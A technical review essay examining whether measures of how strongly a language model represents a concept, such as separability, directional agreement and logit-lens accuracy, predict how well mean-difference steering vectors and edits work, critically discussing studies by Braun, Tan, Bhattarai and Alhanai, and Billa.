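# Whether the strength of a concept's representation predicts how well language models can be steered and edited

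## What it means for a model to represent a concept strongly

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for controlling a language model by changing the numbers it computes internally. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) divide it into two steps, finding how the model encodes a concept and then using that knowledge to change what the model does. In their usage, a concept can be a behaviour, a task, an entity, a piece of knowledge or a personality trait.

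A steering or editing technique that reliably shifts a model toward one trait may do nothing for another, or may push the model the wrong way on about half the prompts. A natural guess is that these techniques work on the concepts a model represents strongly. Whether this is true depends on what "strongly" means, and researchers have used the word for several different measurements.

### From text to hidden states

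A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's current list with information from the tokens before it and adds the result to the list. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, also called an activation. Braun (2025) ran every experiment in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. You can picture each hidden state as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions, lines and distances.

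The output layer turns the last hidden state into a prediction. It holds 4,096 weights for each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the hidden state by these weights to give each token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because a hidden state from a middle layer has the same length as the last one, researchers can also feed it directly to the output layer to see which token scores highest at that stage, a method called the logit lens.

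### Detecting, steering and editing

To detect a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts from a hidden state whether the concept is present. This does not change the model. Researchers usually score the probe by how well it classifies examples that were not used in training.

Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The commonest vector is the mean difference. One of Braun's test questions offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran the model on the question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token in layer 13. The average over 250 impatient versions minus the average over their 250 patient twins gives the steering vector:

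$$\mathbf{s} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{-}$$

Braun then added $\lambda\mathbf{s}$ to the hidden states at the same layer on new questions, using the multiplier $\lambda$ to set the steering strength.

Steering is easy to score when a question has two fixed answers. Braun took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted the logit of the other, and compared the result with and without steering. This gives an average effect, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and a slope, which measures how fast the average logit difference grows as $\lambda$ goes from −1.5 to 1.5. Free text has no such pair of logits, so researchers usually have another model grade it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance. The separate grades matter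 because strong steering can bring out the trait but badly degrade the text.

Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact without an added vector. An edit meant to move a landmark to another city succeeds if the model names the new city, still does so when the question is reworded, and places other landmarks where it did before. Editing and steering can overlap. Wehner and colleagues describe a hybrid in which an honesty vector, found as above, guides the training of a small add-on to the weights.

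### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In the version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. If this holds for a concept, adding more of its vector should add more of the concept, and steering should work.

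*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples; language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that isn't a direction. The survey therefore proposes making the claim about one concept in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The strength of a concept such as "truthfulness" also has to be measured for a given model, layer and set of examples, since it can differ between them.

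A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a model uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites the classical result that a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to hold $m$ features of which $k$ are active at a time. For a million features with a hundred active, that expression is only about 920. However, the result allows the features to be read out nonlinearly, and the paper treats storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly as two separate claims. Superposition can also make steering less precise. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*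 (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the packing. It is trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. The best-known feature found this way is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model began writing about the bridge. Work of this kind conventionally assumes the linear hypothesis, as the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes, so the exceptions to that hypothesis apply to it too.

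### What strength can mean

Separability is how little the hidden states with and without the concept overlap along some line. Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference between each question's two hidden states, averaged over the questions. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Output alignment is how far a concept direction points toward the words that express the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) estimates it with the logit lens, by counting how often the correct next word is already the top prediction at a given layer. For facts, strength can also mean how firmly the model learned them in training, which researchers can estimate from how often the training text repeats a fact or how much probability the model gives to the answer.

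A probe can detect a concept at a layer where steering has no effect. Billa trained a probe that classified examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, including the first, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. The early layers contained the information, but not in a form that the output layer could turn into the right word.

Separability also depends on the direction along which it is measured. Braun shows groups that overlap heavily along the mean difference, while a trained classifier finds another direction that separates them completely. The complete separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions and then measured separation on the same 1,000. With more dimensions than points, a perfect split exists for almost any labelling, even a random one.

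A model can learn a fact well even if the fact scores poorly on a linear measure. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a single linear formula could map countries to their capitals, but none could map companies to their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Later work linked the difference to how often the two names appear together in the training text.

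A probe can show that a model holds information, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this difference by splitting the features a probe relied on into those that the model's own computation also used and those that only the probe used. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. So many of the features with high weight in the probe had little to do with the behaviour that the probe predicted so well.

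### Measuring overlap

Once a researcher has chosen a line, each hidden state becomes a single number, its position along that line. The discriminability index is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^{+} - \text{mean}^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^{+} + \text{var}^{-})}}$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept lies further along the line than a randomly chosen example without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

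For each of two invented concepts, the examples without the concept average −1, the examples with it average +1, and both groups are bell-shaped. The two concepts differ only in the spread (standard deviation) of their groups.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of each group | 0.5 | 2 |
| $d'$ | 4 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Lower group above the midpoint before steering | 2% | 31% |
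| Lower group above the midpoint after steering | 98% | 69% |

The steering vector is the difference between the averages, +2. Adding it moves the lower group's average from −1 to +1. For concept A, the midpoint, 0, is now two spreads below that average, so about 98% of the group is above the midpoint. For concept B, the midpoint is only half a spread below, so 69% of the group is above it. But 31% of concept B's lower group was already above the midpoint, so adding the vector moved 38% of the group across, compared with 95% for concept A.

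Moving an example past the midpoint need not change the model's behaviour, because the researcher chose the midpoint and nothing in the model has to switch there. Behaviour changes only if the later layers react to movement in that direction, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) shows that they react to some directions far more than to others. The vector also moved every example by the same distance in both cases. If the later layers converted position into logits at a constant rate, steering would change the logits equally for the concept with a $d'$ of 4 and the concept with a $d'$ of 1. So the geometry alone does not imply a link between separability and steering. The link needs a further explanation, such as a threshold in the later layers. Bhattarai and Alhanai favour another, that poor separation is a sign that the mean difference has missed the concept's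 true direction.

To compare many concepts, researchers correlate their strength with their steerability. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, first replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Suppose five concepts have $d'$ values of 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, and steering effects of 2.6, 2.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The two orders differ only in that the second and third concepts are swapped, so $\rho$ is 0.9.

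### The prediction

The prediction under test is that concepts scoring higher on a measure of strength, taken before any intervention, change more, and more reliably, when someone steers or edits them. Bhattarai and Alhanai proposed this for steering and found a correlation of $r = 0.76$ across six models and 38 datasets. Their measure is related to $d'$ but counts spread in every dimension, not only along a single line. They note that the result is a correlation and that a third factor could be driving both strength and steerability. The prediction is less certain for editing, because a fact that training fixed firmly might be easy to locate but hard to overwrite.

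Strong concepts that are hard to steer and weak ones that are easy to steer would count against the claim that strength predicts steerability, if there were enough of them to flatten the correlation. Bas and Novak report that, across 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had no relation to steering success ($r = -0.045$). But they used the raw difference, without dividing by the spread, and by that measure concepts A and B above are equally strong. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found no relationship between a probe's AUROC and the steering effect in any of its models, but it compared only four types of cue, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

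The relationship between a concept's representation strength and how well a model can be steered or edited may also begin only above some level of strength. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effect of deleting directions linked to a model's giving way on an answer. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, while deleting one with a score of 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, but if there is one, a study whose concepts all fell below it would find no relationship and would wrongly appear to refute it.

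A failed intervention is not always evidence against the claim that strongly represented concepts are easier to steer or edit. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set a check in advance that steering toward a different answer should produce that answer at least sometimes. It did so in none of 400 cases, and the paper drew no conclusion either way because the steering method could have been at fault. A fair refutation needs a method that works on some concepts but fails on others that score just as high on the same measure of representation strength.

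## Behaviour questionnaires: separation of examples and steering success

Testing the prediction requires many concepts, each with paired examples and a steering score on a common scale. Most work so far has used Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of more than 100 question sets generated by a language model. Each set has about 1,000 questions on one behaviour or attitude, such as seeking wealth, accepting changes to one's goals or subscribing to utilitarianism. Every question has two answers (A/B or Yes/No), one of which shows the behaviour.

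### Behaviours that steered and behaviours that reversed

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from this collection, and tested the vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Earlier work had mostly reported average effects, but Tan and colleagues also computed the slope of the logit difference against the multiplier $\lambda$ for each question. A negative slope marks a wrong-way example, on which the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to bring out.

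For every behaviour, steering shifted the answers to some questions in the wrong direction. In the dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals, most questions clustered around a high positive slope. Datasets with weak average effects more often split into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, steering had the wrong effect on almost half the questions, and these opposing effects mostly cancelled, leaving a small positive average.

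Part of the variation between questions came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour so that the difference between "A" and "B" would cancel out of the vector. The vectors still worked better when the answer matching the behaviour had a particular letter or word, and the letter that worked better differed between datasets. This effect accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

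Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The ordering also stayed fairly similar when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour ($\rho = 0.891$ for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen). They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not of the model. They didn't establish which property, but suggested that the unsteerable behaviours might not have a linear representation, or might each be several behaviours under one name.

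### Measuring the geometry before steering

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for that property in the hidden states. They took 36 datasets from the collection, kept Llama 2-7B-Chat and layer 13, built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun's thesis extends the analysis.

If $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ is the difference between the two hidden states for question $i$, and the steering vector $\mathbf{s}$ is the average of these differences, directional agreement is

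$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

To compute $d'$, they projected each hidden state $\mathbf{a}$ onto the line through the two groups' averages. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as the midpoint between the averages, its position is

$$\kappa = \frac{2(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}$$

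On this scale, the group without the behaviour averages −1 and the group with it averages 1, so $d'$ depends only on how widely each group spreads around its average.

Adding the vector once ($\lambda = 1$) moved about a third of all test questions in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, where 50% is what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce. The six most steerable datasets gained between 2.12 and 3.15 on the logit difference, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, and 9.5% to 22.5% of their examples moved in the wrong direction.

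Datasets with higher directional agreement or higher $d'$ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer examples that steering shifted in the wrong direction. The rank correlations were statistically significant for both measures, but they could still be fairly weak, because with 36 datasets any rank correlation above roughly 0.33 is significant at the 5% level.

An appendix table in the thesis allows a closer estimate, because it ranks the 36 datasets by steerability and shows how closely vectors built from small samples of each match the vector built from the full sample. This stability is higher when the differences point the same way, because their average then settles with fewer examples. The rank correlation between stability and steerability is about 0.74. The datasets ranked 29th and 32nd for steerability are the two clear exceptions. They were hard to steer, but their stability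 scores of 0.87 and 0.90 were about as high as those of the five most steerable datasets.

The lengths of the differences help explain why some datasets steer poorly. A single question's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. Since the lengths vary little within a dataset, these ratios imply a directional agreement of roughly 0.5 for the best datasets and under 0.25 for the worst. Even for the behaviours that steer well, then, a single direction fits the questions only partly.

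The cancellation also complicates the correlation with effect size. Braun added the raw vector without rescaling it to a common length, so a dataset with poor agreement got a shorter vector and a weaker push. This alone may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. The share of wrong-way examples is better evidence because it is less affected by vector length, since a weak push in the right direction still counts as right.

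Overlap along the line can't fully explain the wrong-way examples either. Adding the vector moves every hidden state by the same two units toward the positive average, so overlap between the groups should weaken the effects, not reverse them. Directional agreement suggests a more direct explanation. If the two answers to a question differ along a direction that points away from $\mathbf{s}$, adding $\mathbf{s}$ pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

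### Seven ways of writing the prompt

A vector might also fail because the prompts used to build it elicited the behaviour badly. To test this, Braun and colleagues built seven types of prompt, each with one or more of three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction before the question to answer as someone who has (or lacks) the trait, and five worked examples before the question. When the answer was not filled in, the contrast came entirely from opposite instructions or opposite examples.

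Different prompt types often produced very different vectors. For the same dataset, the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. Their steering effects were nonetheless similar. Every type had a positive average effect, none was consistently best, and each shifted the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. Datasets that produced effective vectors with one type tended to do so with the others, and many of the correlations between types were above 0.8.

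None of the types worked consistently on the failing datasets. If poor wording had made a particular vector fail, a vector pointing in a different direction should have worked on at least some of them. Braun infers that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts won't fix it.

The inference is reasonable but goes a little too far. Braun tested all seven types on the same underlying questions in the same format, so badly written or ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern as a badly represented behaviour. The results were also much less consistent within datasets. The prompt type had a good deal of influence on which questions shifted in the wrong direction, and the results of the five-example vectors were negatively correlated with those of several other types.

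When prompts contained an instruction but no filled-in answer, vectors from small samples had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the full-sample vector in all 36 datasets, including the lowest-ranked ones. The differences between pairs became far more consistent, but steering did not improve. A likely reason is that every question in a dataset came with the same two opposing instructions, so every difference contained the contrast between those two texts. Directional agreement can therefore rise without steerability improving. It seems useful for comparing datasets that share a prompt format, but much less useful for comparing formats.

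### Separation along other directions

In the thesis, Braun also measured $d'$ along the directions found by trained classifiers, which separated the examples even in the poorly steerable datasets. Braun tested whether this $d'$ ranked the datasets in the same order as $d'$ along the mean difference.

The two orders were significantly correlated for logistic regression but not for linear discriminant analysis. The latter finds the direction that maximises the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them, and so corrects for the shape of each group. Among datasets in the lower middle of the ranking, separation along this direction barely changed as steerability fell.

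Braun nevertheless concludes that separation along any linear projection predicts reliable steering. The result for linear discriminant analysis doesn't support this. The evidence supports the narrower claim that steering works better when the groups separate along the line used for steering. A behaviour can be easy to detect along some other direction and still be hard to steer with the mean difference.

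### Signal and noise in six newer models

Braun's results come from one model and one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a broader test on 38 datasets: 26 on personas from the same collection, five of true and false statements, and seven on safety knowledge. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). They built the vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability at each layer on the other half.

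Their main measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' averages. $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the groups' covariance matrices, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the variance in every dimension. The ratio equals $d'^2/2$ multiplied by the share of the total variance that lies along the steering line, so two concepts with the same $d'$ can have quite different signal-to-noise ratios. With a $d'$ of 4, for example, the ratio is 0.4 if 5% of the variance lies along the line and 0.08 if 1% does.

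Each cell below gives the correlation with steerability, Pearson first and then Spearman.

| Model | SNR | SNR, layer controlled | SNR, dataset controlled | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
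| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.73 |

The uncontrolled correlations treat every combination of dataset and layer as one point, so they mix differences between concepts with differences between layers. Controlling for layer subtracts each layer's average from both quantities, which tests whether better-separated concepts are easier to steer. The correlations hardly fall, so the relationship isn't only due to some layers having better separation and steering for all concepts. Controlling for dataset tests whether a given concept steers best at the layers where it is best separated. With this control, the Pearson correlations stay high but the rank correlations drop, to 0.43 for Qwen 3 14B.

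Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It has the highest Pearson correlation in most cases, but directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models, and the two are about equally good. The paper also tested two more complex measures of the geometry. Manifold capacity, which reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, did somewhat worse (Pearson 0.47 to 0.76), and the intrinsic dimension of the pair differences was a weak predictor (0.16 to 0.39).

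Their confidence intervals are narrow, for example 0.65 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but they probably understate the uncertainty about a new behaviour because the data points come from only 38 datasets, each measured at different layers. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variance in steerability unexplained.

The problem with vector length also applies here, because steerability is the slope per multiple of the raw vector, and the square of that vector's length is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated the numerator alone with steerability on the persona datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the Pearson correlation was 0.60 to 0.72 for the numerator and 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio, and in Qwen 3 4B the numerator predicted steerability better than the ratio did. In the two Llama models, the numerator's correlation was close to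 zero (−0.03 and 0.12), while the ratio's was 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing by the spread therefore improves the prediction, at least in Llama, but part of the prediction in the other models may only reflect the larger effect of longer vectors. Giving all vectors at a layer the same length before measuring the slope would show how much of the prediction is due to length.

### Simulating superposition

Bhattarai and Alhanai wanted to know why separation predicts steerability. Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, so they built artificial hidden states and set the direction themselves.

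Each artificial hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors. One of them, $\mathbf{v}_0$, represents the behaviour. Its average weight is higher in the positive group than in the negative group by a gap $g$ of between 0.2 and 1.8. At the same time, $k$ randomly selected background features are active, where $k$ is between 20 and 120. There are between one and 100 features per dimension in total, so most of the simulated spaces contain far more features than dimensions, as in superposition. The simulation also varies how much the features may overlap, with the maximum cosine set between 0.04 and 0.24. For each of 6,000 runs, Bhattarai and Alhanai drew 400 pairs and computed the mean difference as usual.

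They then compared the signal-to-noise ratio with three properties of the simulation. Its rank correlation with recovery, defined as the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction $\mathbf{v}_0$, was 0.91. The correlation was only −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the maximum overlap, the latter not significant. Directional agreement gave almost identical correlations. They conclude that separation predicts steering because it tracks how closely the mean difference matches the true direction, rather than how crowded the space is.

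The 0.91 is less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the way averages work. The background features have the same distribution in both groups, so with unlimited data they would cancel completely and the mean difference would point exactly along $\mathbf{v}_0$. With $n$ pairs, some random noise is left over. If $T$ is the total variance in the denominator of the ratio, the noise has an expected squared length of $T/n$. The squared recovery is then approximately

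$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+T/n}\approx 1-\frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}}$$

With the number of pairs fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio practically determines recovery. For 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 implies a recovery of about 0.71, and a ratio of 0.025 implies about 0.95. The weak correlation with $k$ is also partly due to the chosen ranges. The number of active features, and the noise with it, varies about sixfold, while $g^2$ varies 81-fold and so accounts for most of the variation in the ratio.

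In this simulation, a vector misses the true direction only because there are too few examples. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the main problem in the questionnaires. Braun found that for most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs, and many of those stable vectors still steered poorly.

Contamination is the more worrying possibility. Suppose the answers showing a behaviour also tend to be longer or more polite. Politeness would then differ between the groups on average, and no number of examples would remove it from the vector. It could even raise the signal-to-noise ratio while pulling the vector away from the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulation excludes such differences by design. Their explanation may still be right for real models, but the simulation can't be used to tell whether it is, or whether well-separated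 vectors sometimes point at something other than the behaviour.

### Choosing layers and predicting single examples

If separation predicts steerability, $d'$ could make it easier to choose a layer, since computing it requires only the hidden states of the training pairs, whereas finding the best layer by trial requires steering at each one. *Predictable Steering*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, tested this on five multiple-choice behaviour datasets with Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. It reports that $d'$ reliably identified the best layer for each behaviour. The dataset-controlled correlations in Bhattarai and Alhanai's table are consistent with this, though the lower rank correlations suggest that the method will sometimes pick a good layer rather than the best one.

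Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on single examples, using the position of a generated token's hidden state on the line between the two averages. This worked for datasets with a high $d'$. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted with actual successes and failures and is 0 for guessing. The score rose and fell with $d'$ from layer to layer. This result is closer to a mechanism than a correlation across datasets is, because it connects a hidden state's position to the outcome for the same example. Its practical value is less clear, since Braun's results suggest that datasets with a high $d'$ already have the fewest wrong-way examples.

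### What else could produce the correlation

None of these experiments tested whether changing how well a model separates a behaviour improves steering. Braun suggests that directional agreement, separation and steerability may all result from one cause, a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. A causal test would require shaping the representation during training, which Braun considered infeasible. If there is a common cause, the scores can still predict whether a vector will work, but raising a behaviour's score may not make it steerable. The instruction prompts already show one way that raising the score can fail to help.

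The multiple-choice format could be a less interesting common cause of poor separation and weak steering. Researchers record the hidden state at the answer token, where it has to encode both the letter "A" or "B" and the meaning of the answer. Randomising the letters removes most of the letter difference from the average, but not from the individual pairs, half of which contain "A minus B" and the other half "B minus A". If the letter dominates the hidden state, the pair differences point in opposing directions, the groups spread out, and the vector is short. Directional agreement, $d'$ and the steering effect would then all be low, even if the model represented the behaviour well in ordinary text. The letter biases that Tan and colleagues found make this explanation plausible for at least some datasets. Braun treats those biases as one case of a more general directional disagreement, which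 may be true, but the experiments don't show how much disagreement would remain without the letters.

Bhattarai and Alhanai's true-and-false and safety datasets cover more subjects but keep the two-option format. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work in which shifts in multiple-choice answers generally accompanied shifts in free text, and note that they did not measure fluency. Bas and Novak's free-text experiment found no relationship between separation and steering success, but its measure of separation ignored the spread of the examples.

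All the correlations in this section also come from one technique, adding the mean difference. Braun expects them to carry over to other methods that add a fixed vector, but is unsure about methods that transform the hidden state in more complicated ways. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found substantial variability, so the agreement between two models in Tan and colleagues' experiment may not extend to steering in general. A low $d'$ is decent evidence that the mean difference will steer a multiple-choice answer unreliably, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour can't be steered by other means.

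## Next-word tests: whether the output layer can read the concept

The questionnaire studies compared two groups of hidden states with each other. Billa instead asked whether the model's output layer could already turn a hidden state into the right word, so strength here means output alignment. The prediction is that adding a mean difference works for the concepts, and at the layers, where the output layer can do this.

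### Reading a middle layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's output layer directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a researcher might take the last token's hidden state at layer 20, rescale it with the normalisation that the model usually applies after its final layer, and multiply it by the output weights. If "France" gets the highest score, the output layer can read the answer at layer 20.

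The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then show nonsense. In practice, each layer adds to the existing hidden state, which tends to keep the coordinates similar. The lens can still miss information that the model holds. Given a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some models and proposed a version that learns a correction for each layer.

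Billa's measure is the accuracy of the logit lens at layer $\ell$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac{\text{prompts whose correct next word scores highest at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts for the concept}}$$

For comparison, Billa trained a small neural network, a nonlinear probe, at each layer to adjust the hidden state before it goes to the output layer. The gap between accuracy with and without the probe is meant to show how much of the concept is present in a form the output layer can't use directly. On geography prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the best accuracy was 100% with the probe and 28% without it. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the probe reached 91% at layer 5, while the output layer alone couldn't read any answers until layer 18.

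The gap is hard to interpret because the probe may be accurate at an early layer by computing the answer itself, even if the model has not yet computed it. The probe has about 2.4 million weights and is trained on the correct answers. To continue the weekdays, it only has to detect "Wednesday" in the hidden state and learn that "Thursday" follows.

### Comparing concepts in one format

Billa began with five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations ("The opposite of hot is") and analogies. For each family, Billa chose one answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and used the mean difference between the prompts with that answer and the rest as the steering vector. The steering effect is the rise in the answer's probability after adding this vector to the other prompts.

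When Billa compared steerability across families with different formats, its rank correlation with logit-lens accuracy was only 0.18 ($p = 0.54$). These figures imply about 14 data points, so the test was weak, and there are other good reasons for it to miss a relationship. The accuracy for geography averages over capitals, continents and languages, while the steering effect is for "Spanish" alone. The vectors also came from very different numbers of prompts, with 56 for "Spanish" and three for "dark", the analogy target.

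Billa then built 25 families with the same design. Each has two possible single-token answers, such as Europe/Asia or metal/wood. About 22 items per answer and four sentence templates give roughly 88 prompts per answer. Steering data exist for 24 families, or 23 on some models. For each family, Billa compared the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The table gives the rank correlations, with the number of families in brackets.

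| Model | All families | Families with peak accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The contrast with 0.18 is a reason for caution in any comparison between concepts. The number of possible answers, the wording of the prompts and the number of examples all affect both the strength score and the steering score, and can hide a relationship between them. A null result from a mixed set of concepts is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. The high correlations found with the common format apply only to short completions with two possible answers.

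About half the families have both logit-lens accuracy and a steering effect near zero, and these alone would produce a high correlation. The right-hand column excludes them to remove this floor effect. Among the remaining families, the correlation stays high in three models but drops to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, where it isn't statistically significant. Billa describes this as a weakness on smaller models, but size can't be the whole explanation because Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five, has the highest correlation.

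### Screening concepts before steering

Billa derives a rule of thumb from this result. Steering with the mean difference will have almost no effect if a concept's peak accuracy is below 0.05, and will probably work if it is above 0.1. On Gemma-2-2B, the first half of the rule holds very well, since no family with peak accuracy below 0.05 gained more than 0.008 in probability. The second half is much less reliable. Of the 12 families with peak accuracy above 0.1, only five gained more than 0.1 in probability, and the other seven gained between 0.006 and 0.064.

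Billa discusses two exceptions. For even/odd, the output layer gave the right word on 26.5% of prompts, but the gain from steering was only 0.006. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output layer, the target word ranked about 15,000th among some 256,000 tokens. The vector's length was also only 14, compared with 113 for Europe/Asia. For he/she, Billa's discussion reports a gain of 0.012 and attributes the small gain to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4. But that probability still leaves plenty of room to rise, and the full table of results lists a gain of 0.151, among the largest, so he/she may not be an exception. Plant/animal is a clearer exception, with an accuracy of 49% and a gain of 0.038.

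A possible reason for such cases is that logit-lens accuracy doesn't require the output layer to tell the two answers apart. The families are balanced, so a model that always answered "even" would score 50%. No family on Gemma-2-2B scored above that, and a score of 26.5% could reflect only that the output layer favors the right kind of word. Separate accuracies for the two answers would show whether it also distinguishes between them. On Llama-3.1-8B, Europe/Asia reached about 70%, which a constant answer can't explain.

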